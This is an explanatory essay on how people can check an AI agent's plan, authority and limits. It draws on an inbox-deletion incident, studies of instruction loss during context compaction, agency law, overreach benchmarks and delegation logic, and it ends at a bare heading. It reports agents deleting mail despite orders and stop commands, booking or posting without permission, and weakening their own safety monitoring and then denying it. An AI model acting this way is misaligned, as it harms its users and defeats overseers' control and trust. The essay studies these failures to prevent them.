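# Getting an AI agent to explain its plan so that people can check its authority and limits

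## What a person needs to know before letting an agent act

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for someone by using software tools, often taking many actions in a row without waiting for a person between steps. It might sort a mailbox, book travel or change the code of a website. Since a mistake can do damage before anyone notices, a careful user may want the agent to explain first what it is going to do, why it is allowed to do it, and which limits it will respect. Agents built on language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text) write such explanations easily, but it is much harder to establish whether an explanation matches what the agent will do and whether the actions it describes are allowed.

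### The inbox incident

In February 2026, an agent trashed and archived a large amount of email belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab (Goldman, 2026). Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took messages from her phone. It had handled a small test inbox without trouble for weeks. She then pointed it at her real inbox and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

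The agent started deleting anyway. In the screenshots Yue posted, its commands have comments attached. Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* quotes several, including one for a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than February 15 that was not already on a "keep list". At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on and whether the agent could describe what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, in different words, but the agent kept issuing commands. She stopped it by running to the computer and killing the processes. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers later told her that OpenClaw's software recognises a plain "stop", but none of her three messages was exactly that.

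Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman says the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the agent told Yue it had deleted hundreds of emails. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes their exchange most fully. Yue reminded the agent that she had asked it to do nothing until she approved, and asked whether it remembered. The agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." It apologized and said it had written a hard rule into its memory to show the plan, get explicit approval, and then execute.

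Most of the terms for discussing such cases apply to this one. Yue was the *principal*, the person (or organisation) on whose behalf an agent acts. A *plan* is the course of action an agent intends, whether written down or only implicit in its computation. The agent's *authority* was what she had allowed it to do, expressly or by implication, which was to read mail and make suggestions. Its *access*, what the software technically let it do, was much wider, because it could trash messages without her approval. Her "don't action until I tell you to" was a *constraint*, a limit that holds even when breaking it would help the task, as it would here because deleting messages is the fastest way to empty an inbox. An action outside the agent's authority is *overreach* even if it does no harm, so deleting a newsletter that Yue would have deleted herself still counts. Yue was also the *reviewer*,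 the person asked to approve, change or refuse a plan or an action, though in a company the reviewer may be someone who never gave the instruction.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concludes from the incident that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Yue's instruction limited the agent's authority but not its access, so the limit held only as long as the agent kept following the instruction.

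### How an instruction can drop out

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines an agent as an application that repeatedly calls a language model and executes the actions the model requests. In a case like Yue's, one turn of that loop goes roughly like this. The program sends the model a long text containing the user's instruction, the chat so far and the results of earlier commands. The model might respond with a request to fetch the next twenty messages. The program runs the command, adds the messages to the text and calls the model again. Nobody scripts the order of the steps, and Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) defines agents by the fact that they direct their own processes and tool use.

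That text is the model's working memory of the job, and it has a maximum length, the *context window*. Several hundred emails fill it quickly. OpenClaw, like most agent programs, then *compacts* the text by replacing the older part with a short summary, and the model continues from there. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer has it. Yue believed that her instruction was lost this way, but she was not certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply to someone who suspected a leftover instruction to "be proactive". She said she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand, but maybe she had missed something.

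Her explanation is at least a plausible one, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, got the same behaviour in a laboratory copy of the case. They gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and told it to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. Compaction came at 100,000 tokens. Afterwards a scripted user sent only phrases like "Keep going", and never permission to delete. From 20 compacted runs, each continued with five different phrases, they got 100 sessions:

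- Before compaction, no session contained a deletion.
- After it, 30 of the 100 did, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had lost the rule.
- When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, 13 of the 100 still contained a deletion.

The summary still contained the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 2 of those 25 (8 percent), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37 percent). The exact rates don't deserve much weight, because the sessions came from only twenty summaries and the model, gpt-oss-120b, was fairly weak. The pattern still looks solid enough, and losing the rule accounts for most of the deletions, though not all.

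A summary can keep the task and lose the limit on it because, as Wang and colleagues point out, compaction aims to preserve continuity, meaning the objective, the state of the work and the next steps. In one of their sessions, the summary dropped the rule and also changed the task from *suggesting* deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. Stronger models have the same weakness. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied real sessions between programmers and coding agents and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Their explanation is that an agent can recover the goal and its progress by re-reading its files, but a rule the user typed into the chat often exists nowhere else.

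Anthropic counts four layers that produce an agent's behaviour: the model, the surrounding program (the *harness*), the tools and the environment. The model writes the explanation of the plan, but another part of the system determines what the model reads. A step in the harness can make that explanation out of date, even if it was accurate when the model wrote it.

### Four claims behind a plan

Suppose the agent had sent Yue a plan before running its first command. It would list every message, mark the old newsletters and expired notices, send her the list, and wait. Yue would need four separate things to be true before she could rely on this plan, even though it sounds fine.

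1. The stated plan is the real one.
2. Its factual assumptions hold.
3. Each step, and the steps taken together, fall within the agent's authority.
4. The agent will keep to it.

Any of these can fail while the other three hold, and the inbox case, with a few details changed, is enough to show it.

If Yue is right about compaction, the agent failed in February because it didn't keep to its plan. As far as anyone can tell, it originally planned to make suggestions and wait, and nothing in that plan was false or forbidden. Compaction would then have changed the text the model worked from, and the plan with it. Yue trusted the agent because it had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but those trials couldn't have revealed this failure, because by her account only the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction.

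If we instead treat the "nuclear option" comment as the plan, the agent's explanation was candid. It named the cut-off date and the exception for the keep list, and a later comment added that the agent would keep looping until everything old was gone. As far as the screenshots show, the agent's commands matched this plan, and it kept to the plan through three orders to stop. The plan's only fault was that Yue had not allowed it, so a reviewer who checked only whether the agent was telling the truth would have approved it.

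Authority can also fail for the whole when it holds for every part. Imagine that Yue had allowed the agent to delete any message of which another copy remained. Two copies of a contract sit in the inbox. Deleting copy A is allowed, since B remains, and deleting copy B is allowed, since A remains. A reviewer who checks each line of the plan against the mailbox as it stands will approve both, and the contract is gone. (How much an instruction like Yue's permits in the first place, and how often agents exceed it, is a larger subject.)

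The person also needs to know which facts the plan assumes. Suppose she had said yes to the nuclear option, authorising the agent to delete everything old that is not on the keep list. Even if the agent states its plan honestly and follows it, the result depends on whether the keep list is complete. Wang and colleagues noticed in early versions of their experiment that the agent might decide it had finished the inbox when it had not, so they made the scripted user report how many messages remained to be listed. If the keep list were drawn from only half the inbox, the agent would delete mail that nobody had looked at.

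The hardest failure to see is a stated plan that differs from the real one, because everything may go well for a while. Say the agent sends Yue its list and explains that it picked senders whose mail she has not opened for a year, when the model actually picked messages containing the word "unsubscribe". In this inbox, both rules select the same messages. The facts in the explanation are correct, the agent is allowed to make suggestions, and it waits as promised. But if Yue writes back "good, do the same every month", she has approved a rule that the agent isn't using. The explanation is not *faithful*, because a faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the behaviour.

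A cruder mismatch occurred in one of the 13 sessions in which the agent deleted mail after the researchers had repeated the rule. The agent asked for confirmation and called the delete command at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. On Yue's phone, this would have looked much like an agent drifting from its plan an hour later, since in both cases the agent had promised to wait but mail was disappearing. The two problems need different precautions. Checking again during the run helps against drift, but if what the agent says contradicts what it does in the same step, a second explanation from it may be no more reliable than the first.

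The agent's confession also doesn't show whether the rule was still in its context when the agent broke it. Yue's question had just restated the rule, so the model could have written "Yes, I remember. And I violated it" from the question alone. The confession therefore doesn't disprove Yue's explanation that the rule had dropped out, even though it reads like an admission that the agent knew the rule and broke it. It doesn't confirm her explanation either, since the laboratory agent sometimes deleted mail with the rule still in its context.

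### Understandable, acceptable, checkable

People ask an agent to explain its plan for different reasons, and an explanation that serves one may be useless for another. An explanation can make the plan *understandable*, so that the reviewer knows what would happen. It can make the plan *acceptable*, so that the reviewer is content for it to happen. Or it can make the plan *checkable*, by giving the reviewer something to compare with a record that exists independently of the explanation.

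Yue understood the "nuclear option" perfectly well and found it unacceptable. The agent's apology was contrite, conceded the point and promised exactly the procedure she had wanted all along. But the tone of an apology isn't evidence for any of the four claims, and Landymore worried that Yue or someone like her might take the agent at its word.

A reviewer's acceptance of a plan is evidence of what she thinks of it, but only sometimes evidence that the agent has authority to carry it out. If Yue is both the reviewer and the principal, her yes does grant authority up to a point. But it covers the plan as the agent described it to her, and if the description was vague or wrong, it is unclear what she has agreed to. People also approve things they never asked for. In an experiment by Yan, most of the overreach that got through under users' own permission rules did so after the user had approved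 it.

A checkable version of the inbox plan would list the messages to be trashed, so that Yue could open a few and see whether they were junk. It would also state how many messages the agent had read, so that she could compare that with the number in the mailbox, and point to the message in which she gave permission. Finding that message need not depend on the model's memory, because according to *Compaction*, a page in OpenClaw's current documentation, the full conversation stays on disk and compaction changes only what the model sees next. Yue could check such a plan even if it was dull and hard to read, as a list of three thousand message numbers would be, and she might still reject it afterward.

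When a reviewer gets information also matters. After the incident, Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, asked on stage at the Mobile World Congress how people can delegate to agents in a trusted way. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she wants an end-to-end audit that shows what went wrong and who is responsible. The good records such an audit needs would also help a reviewer beforehand, but when the reviewer is deciding whether to let the agent start, there is no record yet of what it will do.

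Some of the four claims are much easier to check this way than others. Yue could compare the factual assumptions with the mailbox, and the claim of authority with her own words. She could check whether the agent keeps to the plan by reading each command as the agent issues it. She has no comparable record for the claim that the stated plan is the real one, because she would have to compare it with whatever inside the model produces the behaviour. Yue can only partly check the hard rule that the agent wrote into its memory after the incident. She can open the file and see that the rule is there, and Tom's Hardware notes that the file's contents survive compaction. But she can only predict whether the agent will obey the rule the next time it reads it, and in the laboratory version the agent failed in 13 of 100 sessions with the rule freshly repeated.

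## How far an instruction authorises an agent

Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" was clearer than most instructions. People usually tell an agent what result they want and leave the rest unsaid. Vogel's *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (2026) describes how Jason Yeh, an investor, asked an AI assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he ended up with a $200 cancellation fee that he had never approved. "Find" doesn't normally mean "book", but someone who says the same thing to a human secretary on the way into a meeting may expect a confirmed table when they come out.

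### Express, implied and apparent authority

Lawyers have worked for centuries on what an instruction permits without saying so, because employees, brokers and other human agents also act on short instructions. In the United States, the standard summary of the judge-made rules is the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency. Under its rules (*Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006), an agent has *actual authority* if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the action. The agent has a duty to stay within that authority.

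An agent's actual authority includes *express authority* to do what the principal directed and *implied authority* to do whatever is necessary or incidental to it. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of a driver who has to take a package across the country. The driver has implied authority to buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not to sell a house. Custom and the agent's position can also imply authority, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

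Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, discuss a harder case. At three in the afternoon, a manager hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The manager says nothing about cost. The assistant could send it for $75, $100 or $150 and chooses the most expensive courier. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had the authority to do so, given the urgency, the lack of further direction and the fact that people commonly use that courier. Without the urgency, the assistant's authority to spend $150 would look doubtful, even if the manager still said nothing about cost.

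Under the Restatement, if an agent knows what the principal means by certain words in an instruction, that meaning counts, however odd it is. Otherwise the agent has to read the words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context. So a principal who leaves a lot to the agent's discretion may have authorised a reasonable choice that they later regret. But a broad job doesn't authorise the agent to do unrelated things. Open Casebook cites a 2018 case in which a tax and estate-planning attorney signed an arbitration agreement that came with a client's hospital admission form. The court held that the attorney had no authority to sign it.

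An agent has *apparent authority* when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act. The agent can then bind the principal even without actual authority. Suppose Yeh had a human assistant and had honoured months of bookings the assistant made in his name. A restaurant could reasonably treat the next booking as his, even if he had told the assistant that morning to stop. The booking might bind Yeh, but making it would still be overreach. So a shop or bank's willingness to accept an agent's order doesn't show that the principal allowed it. The agent's own assurance that it has permission creates neither actual nor apparent authority.

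In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who asks an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months through an online retail platform, without saying which platform to use, which customers to approach or how to market to them. Kolt thinks that instructions are often, if not always, open to interpretation. Longer instructions help only so much, because a principal can rarely foresee every circumstance and, as Sitkoff (2013) points out, could hardly give instructions for all the ones she does foresee. A principal may also leave a decision open on purpose because the agent's training will make it the better judge when the time comes, as DeMott explains in a passage that Kolt quotes from *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014). An agent would be useless if it treated every gap in its instructions as a prohibition, but dangerous if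 it treated every gap as permission. Kolt adds that the law sometimes requires the agent to ask the principal.

None of this makes software an agent in the legal sense. Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly and instead use it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. The test of reasonable belief only partly fits software because, as Kolt notes, researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows", so there may be no good way to tell what the agent believed. A reviewer can still ask whether a reasonable person with the same messages and files would have read the instruction the same way. That comparison is harder after compaction, when a summary may have dropped a rule. The agent's reading may look reasonable given the text it has left, but a human assistant who forgot an instruction would still have received it.

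### A boundary written in advance

Conventional software sets what each user may do before work starts, so nobody has to interpret how far an instruction extends. Under *role-based access control*, an administrator defines roles such as "reader" and "editor", attaches a list of permissions to each, and gives every user a role. When a user tries to delete a file, the program checks the permissions for their role and allows or refuses the deletion.

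Role-based control draws a sharp line because it ignores the purpose of an action. An editor can delete files, including one her employer wanted to keep. The role determines what she can access, but it determines what she is authorised to do only as far as the administrator could foresee the task. A role without booking rights would have saved Yeh $200, but it would also have prevented a booking when he did want a table. Vogel's advice that permission to read an inbox should not automatically become permission to send email is easy to turn into a role, but an instruction such as "Answer the routine ones" is not easy to define that way.

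Lists of what is in and out of bounds can also have gaps. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, the prompt listed the systems in scope and several that were out of scope, but did not specify how agents could use their internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute thinks this omission may have caused actions it had not authorised.

### Testing agents on ordinary instructions

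In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overreach when only an ordinary-language instruction limits them. Their benchmark (a standard set of tests), AuthorizationBench, appeared in October 2026.

For every task, Zhang and colleagues write an *authorisation contract* containing the principal's instruction, one or more criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions outside the agent's authority. In one task, the principal asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and to consult a forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, and overreaches if it posts on the forum through the principal's account. In the run they describe, the agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the right fix, so they counted the task as complete and the run as overreach.

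The post wasn't necessary, even though people often consult a forum by posting on it, because Zhang and colleagues check that each task can be completed within the agent's authority.

They started from 44 documented cases of overreach, which they found in news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents and research papers. By changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure on the agent, they expanded these to 286 tasks. "Pressure" here means anything in the situation that pushes toward overreach:

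- The permitted route takes more steps than a shortcut.
- An old instruction still seems to apply although its context has changed.
- Somebody without authority remarks that an extra step would be fine.

In the test environment, the agent is technically able to take the listed actions but has no authority to do so. A language model plays the principal. It replies only when the agent contacts it, and refuses any listed action the agent proposes.

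Zhang and colleagues ran each task once in each of 24 configurations, which combined four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses. This produced 6,864 *trajectories*, each a full record of the steps an agent took in one run. The agents overreached in 1,315 of them, or 19.2 percent. The lowest rate was 10.5 percent, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6 percent, for GLM 5.3, both at high effort and in the same harness. OpenAI says its later model GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the newest models may overreach less often than these figures suggest.

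Completing a task did not show that an agent had stayed within its authority. The configurations that completed 93 to 97 percent of their tasks had overreach rates spanning the whole range. A single run without overreach was not much of a guide to other runs either. When Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, about 24 percent of the task-configuration pairs produced overreach at least once.

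They also compared runs under different conditions. In the table, *p* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the condition made no difference.

| Condition | Runs with overreach | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Low / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% | 0.77 |
| Benign pressure / malicious injection | 23.5% / 17.6% | 0.002 |
| Overreach would / would not cause direct harm | 17.9% / 20.8% | 0.12 |
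| Agent did / did not consult the principal before completing the task | 14.0% / 21.6% | below 0.001 |

Longer reasoning made no difference to the rate overall, but the results varied by model. At high effort, the rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 16.2 to 19.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Longer reasoning could help an agent notice a limit it would have missed, but it could also lead the agent to an argument for exceeding one. The experiment doesn't show which of these happened, and none of the changes within a single pairing of model and harness was statistically significant.

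More surprisingly, malicious injections led to less overreach than ordinary inconveniences and misunderstandings did. A malicious injection is text, disguised as a legitimate instruction or approval, that an outsider plants in material the agent will read. The comparison used 87 matched pairs of tasks, and all four models showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest that current safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within their authority. That would fit the result, since an injection looks more like an attack than a colleague's friendly suggestion does. But they didn't test this explanation, and their attacks cover only a few forms of manipulation.

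If training worked mainly by steering agents away from harm, overreach should also be clearly less common where it does damage. The table shows a difference in that direction, but it is small enough to be chance. A test for damage alone would have missed much of the overreach, because 36.6 percent of it occurred in tasks where the listed action causes no direct harm. Such actions still count as overreach. Vogel describes an investor who objected when her assistant emailed someone without consulting her, even though she thought the email itself was harmless.

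### Does asking the principal help?

Agents that consulted the principal before completing the task overreached in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. After adjusting for the model, the harness, the level of effort and the subject area, Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of overreach were still 40 percent lower in the runs where the agent asked a question. The data don't establish that asking more would reduce overreach, because the agents decided for themselves whether to ask, and whatever led them to ask may also have kept them within bounds. If a task's limit is easy to see, for example, an agent may be more likely both to ask about it and to respect it. Adjusting for the subject area doesn't remove that difference between tasks.

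The gap also varies widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort had almost no gap, at 15.3 against 16.8 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort had a large one, at 2.6 against 21.4 percent, but it asked in only 77 of its 858 runs, and those may have been unusual. If asking a question prevented overreach by itself, the effect should be more even across models, unless they ask about very different things.

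Of the 313 overreaching runs that contained a question, 214 contained one only after the first overreach, too late to prevent it. In the other 99, the agent had asked something beforehand and overreached anyway. Most of the 214 runs with only late questions still count as runs that consulted the principal, which may make asking in time look less effective than it is.

The simulated principal had the list of forbidden actions and was told to refuse them, so an honest question about one of them always got the right answer. Real principals may be unavailable, change their minds, tire of confirming things or give in to a persuasive description. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real people before anyone concludes from the association that asking helps. An experiment could also test this by making agents ask in a random half of otherwise identical runs.

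### What the benchmark leaves out

Zhang and colleagues report a 19.2 percent rate of overreach, but they built their tasks from known cases of overreach and put a source of pressure into each one. Everyday work probably contains fewer such difficult situations, so their statement that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what she authorised reads too much into the rate.

The figure may be too low in other respects, because the judging model checks only for the actions that the contract lists. An agent that avoids the forbidden forum post but changes the principal's password counts as staying within its authority, unless the contract also lists changing the password.

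The tasks are also short, with a limit of five minutes and 35 turns of the agent's loop, so they cannot show overreach that develops over days or after one agent has passed work to another. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to it. The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them on this kept them within bounds for longer. A benchmark of five-minute tasks would show little of that weakness, or of the loss of instructions that Wang and colleagues found after compaction.

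Even with a written list of violations, people and software don't always agree on what counts as overreach. A human annotator checked 100 trajectories and agreed with the judging model about overreach in 97. In one of the other three, they disagreed about what the instruction allowed, not about what the agent had done. The principal had asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the performance dates from show records. The AI agent sent the dates with the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The annotator thought the extra details went beyond permission to send dates. The judging model treated them as context, and they didn't match the listed violation, which was sending the full export with guest lists and access codes.

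### What an explanation of authority has to contain

If careful readers can disagree about "dates", a reviewer can check very little when an agent says only "you authorised this" in its plan. She needs to see the words the agent relies on, what it infers from them, and what the principal didn't say. Yeh could have refused the dinner booking in a few seconds if the agent had first told him something like, "You asked me to find open reservations. I take that to include booking one, because good tables go quickly. You didn't mention booking, and this restaurant charges $200 if you cancel."

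The words are the easiest part to check, because the reviewer can look them up in the record of the conversation. The agent should quote them, since a paraphrase may already contain the inference. "You asked me to arrange dinner" would have hidden the whole problem. (When the instruction comes from another agent, the principal's own words may be several steps back.)

A plan should state on its own line what the agent infers an instruction permits, because the agent can draw a wrong inference from a genuine instruction. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which agents read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely told its user that it had not done so, and OpenAI does not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour.

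If the agent writes out its inference, a reviewer can apply the Restatement's test of whether a reasonable person in the agent's position would have drawn it. However, even a reasonable written argument may not be what led the agent to act.

The hardest part of the explanation to write is the list of things the principal left unsaid, because it has no natural end. Yeh didn't mention wine or parking either. Agency law has a usable limit for a related purpose. Under the American Law Institute's text, an agent that wants consent to something that would otherwise breach its duty of loyalty must disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. By that standard, the explanation should include the cancellation fee but not the parking. The agent should also say which omissions it is treating as permission. Yeh may have left the choice of restaurant open because he trusted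 the assistant's taste, but not mentioned booking because it never occurred to him that the assistant might do it. An agent can only list the gaps it notices, so the reviewer may still have to add one it missed.

### When to ask

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions can fill the gap itself or ask the principal. Asking leaves the decision with the principal, but it also gives her back some of the work she wanted to delegate. Kolt makes the same point about human agents, whose requests for clarification take up the principal's time and can undermine the value of delegating.

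If consulting the principal caused the entire drop in overreach on AuthorizationBench, from 21.6 to 14.0 percent, agents would have to consult her in about thirteen tasks to prevent one case. Some of the cases prevented would have done no direct harm. The number of consultations per case would presumably be higher in everyday work, where each task involves less pressure. People who have to answer that many questions may also stop reading them closely. Users in Yan's experiment approved overreach too, so a user's approval may not protect anyone.

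This is a good argument against asking about everything, but some questions matter much more than others. Vogel wants safeguards for the riskier steps, such as making a payment, giving someone new access to an account or passing on sensitive information. In Yeh's case, one short question would have saved $200. The assistant with the urgent document could have wasted at most $75 on the most expensive courier, while waiting for the manager to get off the phone might have meant missing the deadline. It seems right to ask when the inference is weak and a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo, and otherwise to act and report the assumption.

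*When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) proposes requiring fresh authorisation during long jobs whenever the task changes materially, because an agent can keep a legitimate goal and still devise workarounds that go beyond the authority it received for the original task. The system around the agent would decide whether the new action is allowed, so that the agent's drive to finish doesn't determine the answer. The Restatement similarly ends an agent's actual authority once circumstances have changed so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree.

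A material change can be hard to recognise. In the forum task, the agent moves from reading to posting with a single tool call among many. If the agent has to notice that this call is different, the safeguard depends on the same judgement that failed in the first place. Developers can have a separate classifier judge whether the user has consented, but the classifier then has to work out what "consult the forum" allows.

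## Showing where an agent's authority came from

If a principal spoke to an agent directly, a reviewer can look up the words the agent quotes. An agent that got its job from another agent can only quote that other agent, so its claim that "the manager approved this" could be mistaken or made up. To check the claim, a reviewer needs evidence for every link in the *delegation chain*, the sequence of grants that passes authority from a principal to an agent and on to other agents. In the 1990s, computer scientists worked out what such evidence could look like in networks where one machine makes requests to another on a user's behalf.

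### "Says" and "speaks for"

The standard notation comes from *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993). "A *says* s" means that party A has made statement s, which can be a fact ("this is C's public key") or a command ("delete the file"). A party can be a person, a machine, a program or a cryptographic key. In practice, a digital signature usually shows that A said s. If a message verifies under a key that a trusted certificate links to Alice, the message counts as something Alice says.

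"A *speaks for* B" means that whenever A says something, B counts as saying it too. For a statement to count as true or a command as binding, whoever guards the resource must also trust the speaker on that particular matter. "A *controls* s" expresses this trust and means "if A says s, then s holds".

The slides of Abadi's *Calculi for Access Control* give an example in which B controls the deletion of file 1 and lets A speak for B. When A asks to delete files 1 and 2, the rules permit only the deletion of file 1, because B has no control over file 2. But A still gets all of B's authority, which is a lot to give an AI agent. If a manager signs "this agent speaks for me", every statement the agent makes counts as hers, so she needs a narrower grant.

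### An invoice, line by line

Suppose a manager lets an assistant agent approve invoices under 500 euros. The assistant hands the job to a second agent, which approves invoice 1041, for 430 euros. The company's payment system has to decide whether to pay, and it starts from five statements:

1. The manager controls the approval of every invoice. (The payment system's own policy.)
2. The manager says: for any invoice under 500 euros, if the assistant says to approve it, it is approved. (Signed by the manager.)
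3. The assistant says: for any invoice under 500 euros, if the second agent says to approve it, it is approved. (Signed by the assistant.)
4. The second agent says: approve invoice 1041. (Signed by the second agent.)
5. Invoice 1041 is for 430 euros. (The company's records.)

The derivation needs one more rule, which Bauer, Schneider and Felten (2002), in *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, build into their definition of "says". If a party says X, and Y is true, and X and Y together imply Z, then the party also says Z. Three steps follow:

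6. The assistant says: approve invoice 1041. (From 3, 4 and 5.)
7. The manager says: approve invoice 1041. (From 2, 5 and 6.)
8. Invoice 1041 is approved. (From 1 and 7.)

If the invoice were for 620 euros, the derivation would stop before line 6. If the assistant had also signed a version of line 3 that covered invoices up to 5,000 euros, line 6 would succeed but line 7 would fail, because the manager's own grant covers only invoices up to 500 euros. So the assistant can't delegate more authority than it received.

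The manager might be surprised that the invoice gets paid even though line 2 doesn't mention a second agent. This happens because the assistant's signed hand-over counts as its own approval. A manager who wants the assistant itself to look at every invoice needs a rule about who is in the chain, which the 1993 calculus can express. In it, "B for A" means that B acts on A's behalf with a delegation certificate. The simplified procedure that Abadi and colleagues propose for access decisions compares such chains link by link, so an entry for "assistant for manager" would not match a request from "second agent for assistant for manager", which is one link longer.

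The conclusion is also only as reliable as lines 1 to 5. Line 4 shows that somebody with the second agent's key signed an approval, but not that the agent read the invoice or that the goods arrived. Abadi and colleagues leave timestamps out of their logic, so these eight lines would not stop someone from resubmitting last month's approval. A working system has to add expiry dates and a check for repeats.

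### Leaving the proof to the requester

The derivation is easy to find among five statements, but it can be very hard to find among thousands of certificates spread over many organisations. Abadi and colleagues showed that no procedure can settle every question in their full calculus, and that even a fairly general version of the access problem takes exponential time. They restricted the language until a simple algorithm was enough.

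Appel and Felten (1999), in *Proof-carrying authentication*, kept a richer logic and moved the work. Their logic has no general decision procedure, but checking a finished proof is simple, so the requester has to submit a proof with the request. Bauer and colleagues call the technique *proof-carrying authorisation* and built it into a web server and a program that sits beside the user's browser. In their running example, a professor posts the answers to a midterm exam for students in his class, to be read only after 8 p.m.:

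- Alice asks for the page at 9 p.m., and the server replies with a statement she has to prove.
- Her software fails to prove it, asks who may read the page, and learns that the registrar keeps the class list.
- It fetches a signed certificate from the registrar that Alice is taking the course until the end of the semester.
- It assembles a proof and sends it. The server checks that the proof is valid and that it proves the right statement.

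This division of labour suits AI agents because the checker doesn't need to trust the agent's reasoning. A language model can search for the proof by any method, and the checker will reject the proof if a step is wrong. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) describes a similar system that stores the proof, so an auditor can review the decision later without reconstructing what happened inside the agent. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the checker confirm that a request satisfies the policy while keeping some of the facts behind it private.

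Software can therefore verify an agent's claim that the manager authorised an action, but the manager has to grant authority in terms that software can compare, such as "under 500 euros". An instruction like "Pay the routine ones" would have to be interpreted first, and the proof would start from that interpretation rather than from the manager's own words.

### The confused deputy

So far every agent in the chain has used only the authority it got for this job. Real agents hold other permissions too, and Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how this can go wrong. Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could collect usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing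 file, which was in the compiler's directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing information because the compiler had permission to write there.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one to use. Hardy's remedy is a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not pass one for the billing file without already having it.

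The second agent in the invoice example could easily end up in the compiler's position. Suppose it also works for the treasury department and holds a credential for payments of any size. The assistant forwards an invoice for 6,000 euros, and the second agent pays it with the treasury credential. The bank sees a valid credential from its rightful holder. Gallo (2026) points out in *Beyond Proof of Possession* that an agent can present the same key and token in two requests and be entitled to act in only one of them. Its entitlement depends on where the request came from, which the credential doesn't record.

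*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether agents can work out for themselves if a requester is authorised, using 11 model configurations and 100 office tasks. Each task has two versions with different business records, so the requester is authorised in only one. In nearly all the tasks, the request is worded identically in both versions. To pass, an agent must complete the authorised version and do no harm in the other. The best configuration passed 59.8 percent of the pairs.

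Most of the violations happened before the agent made a decision. In an example Zhao and Lin give, someone asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. The agent opens the recipient's confidential bank record while it is still looking up the payment policy. It then finds that the recipient failed verification and correctly refuses to pay, but it has already read a record it had no authority to read. Such premature reads made up 78.3 percent of the violations, while wrong decisions by agents that had gathered enough evidence made up only 9.3 percent.

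In a separate set of 12 tasks where reading a record needed prior authorisation, Zhao and Lin told the agents which checks to perform, but not the results. The success rates of the four models tested, which had ranged from 30.6 to 86.1 percent, all rose to at least 97.2 percent. The agents could evidently apply the rules once they knew which ones mattered. This is a good reason for a plan to list its authorisation checks before the first step that opens anything confidential.

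### Narrowing authority at each hand-over

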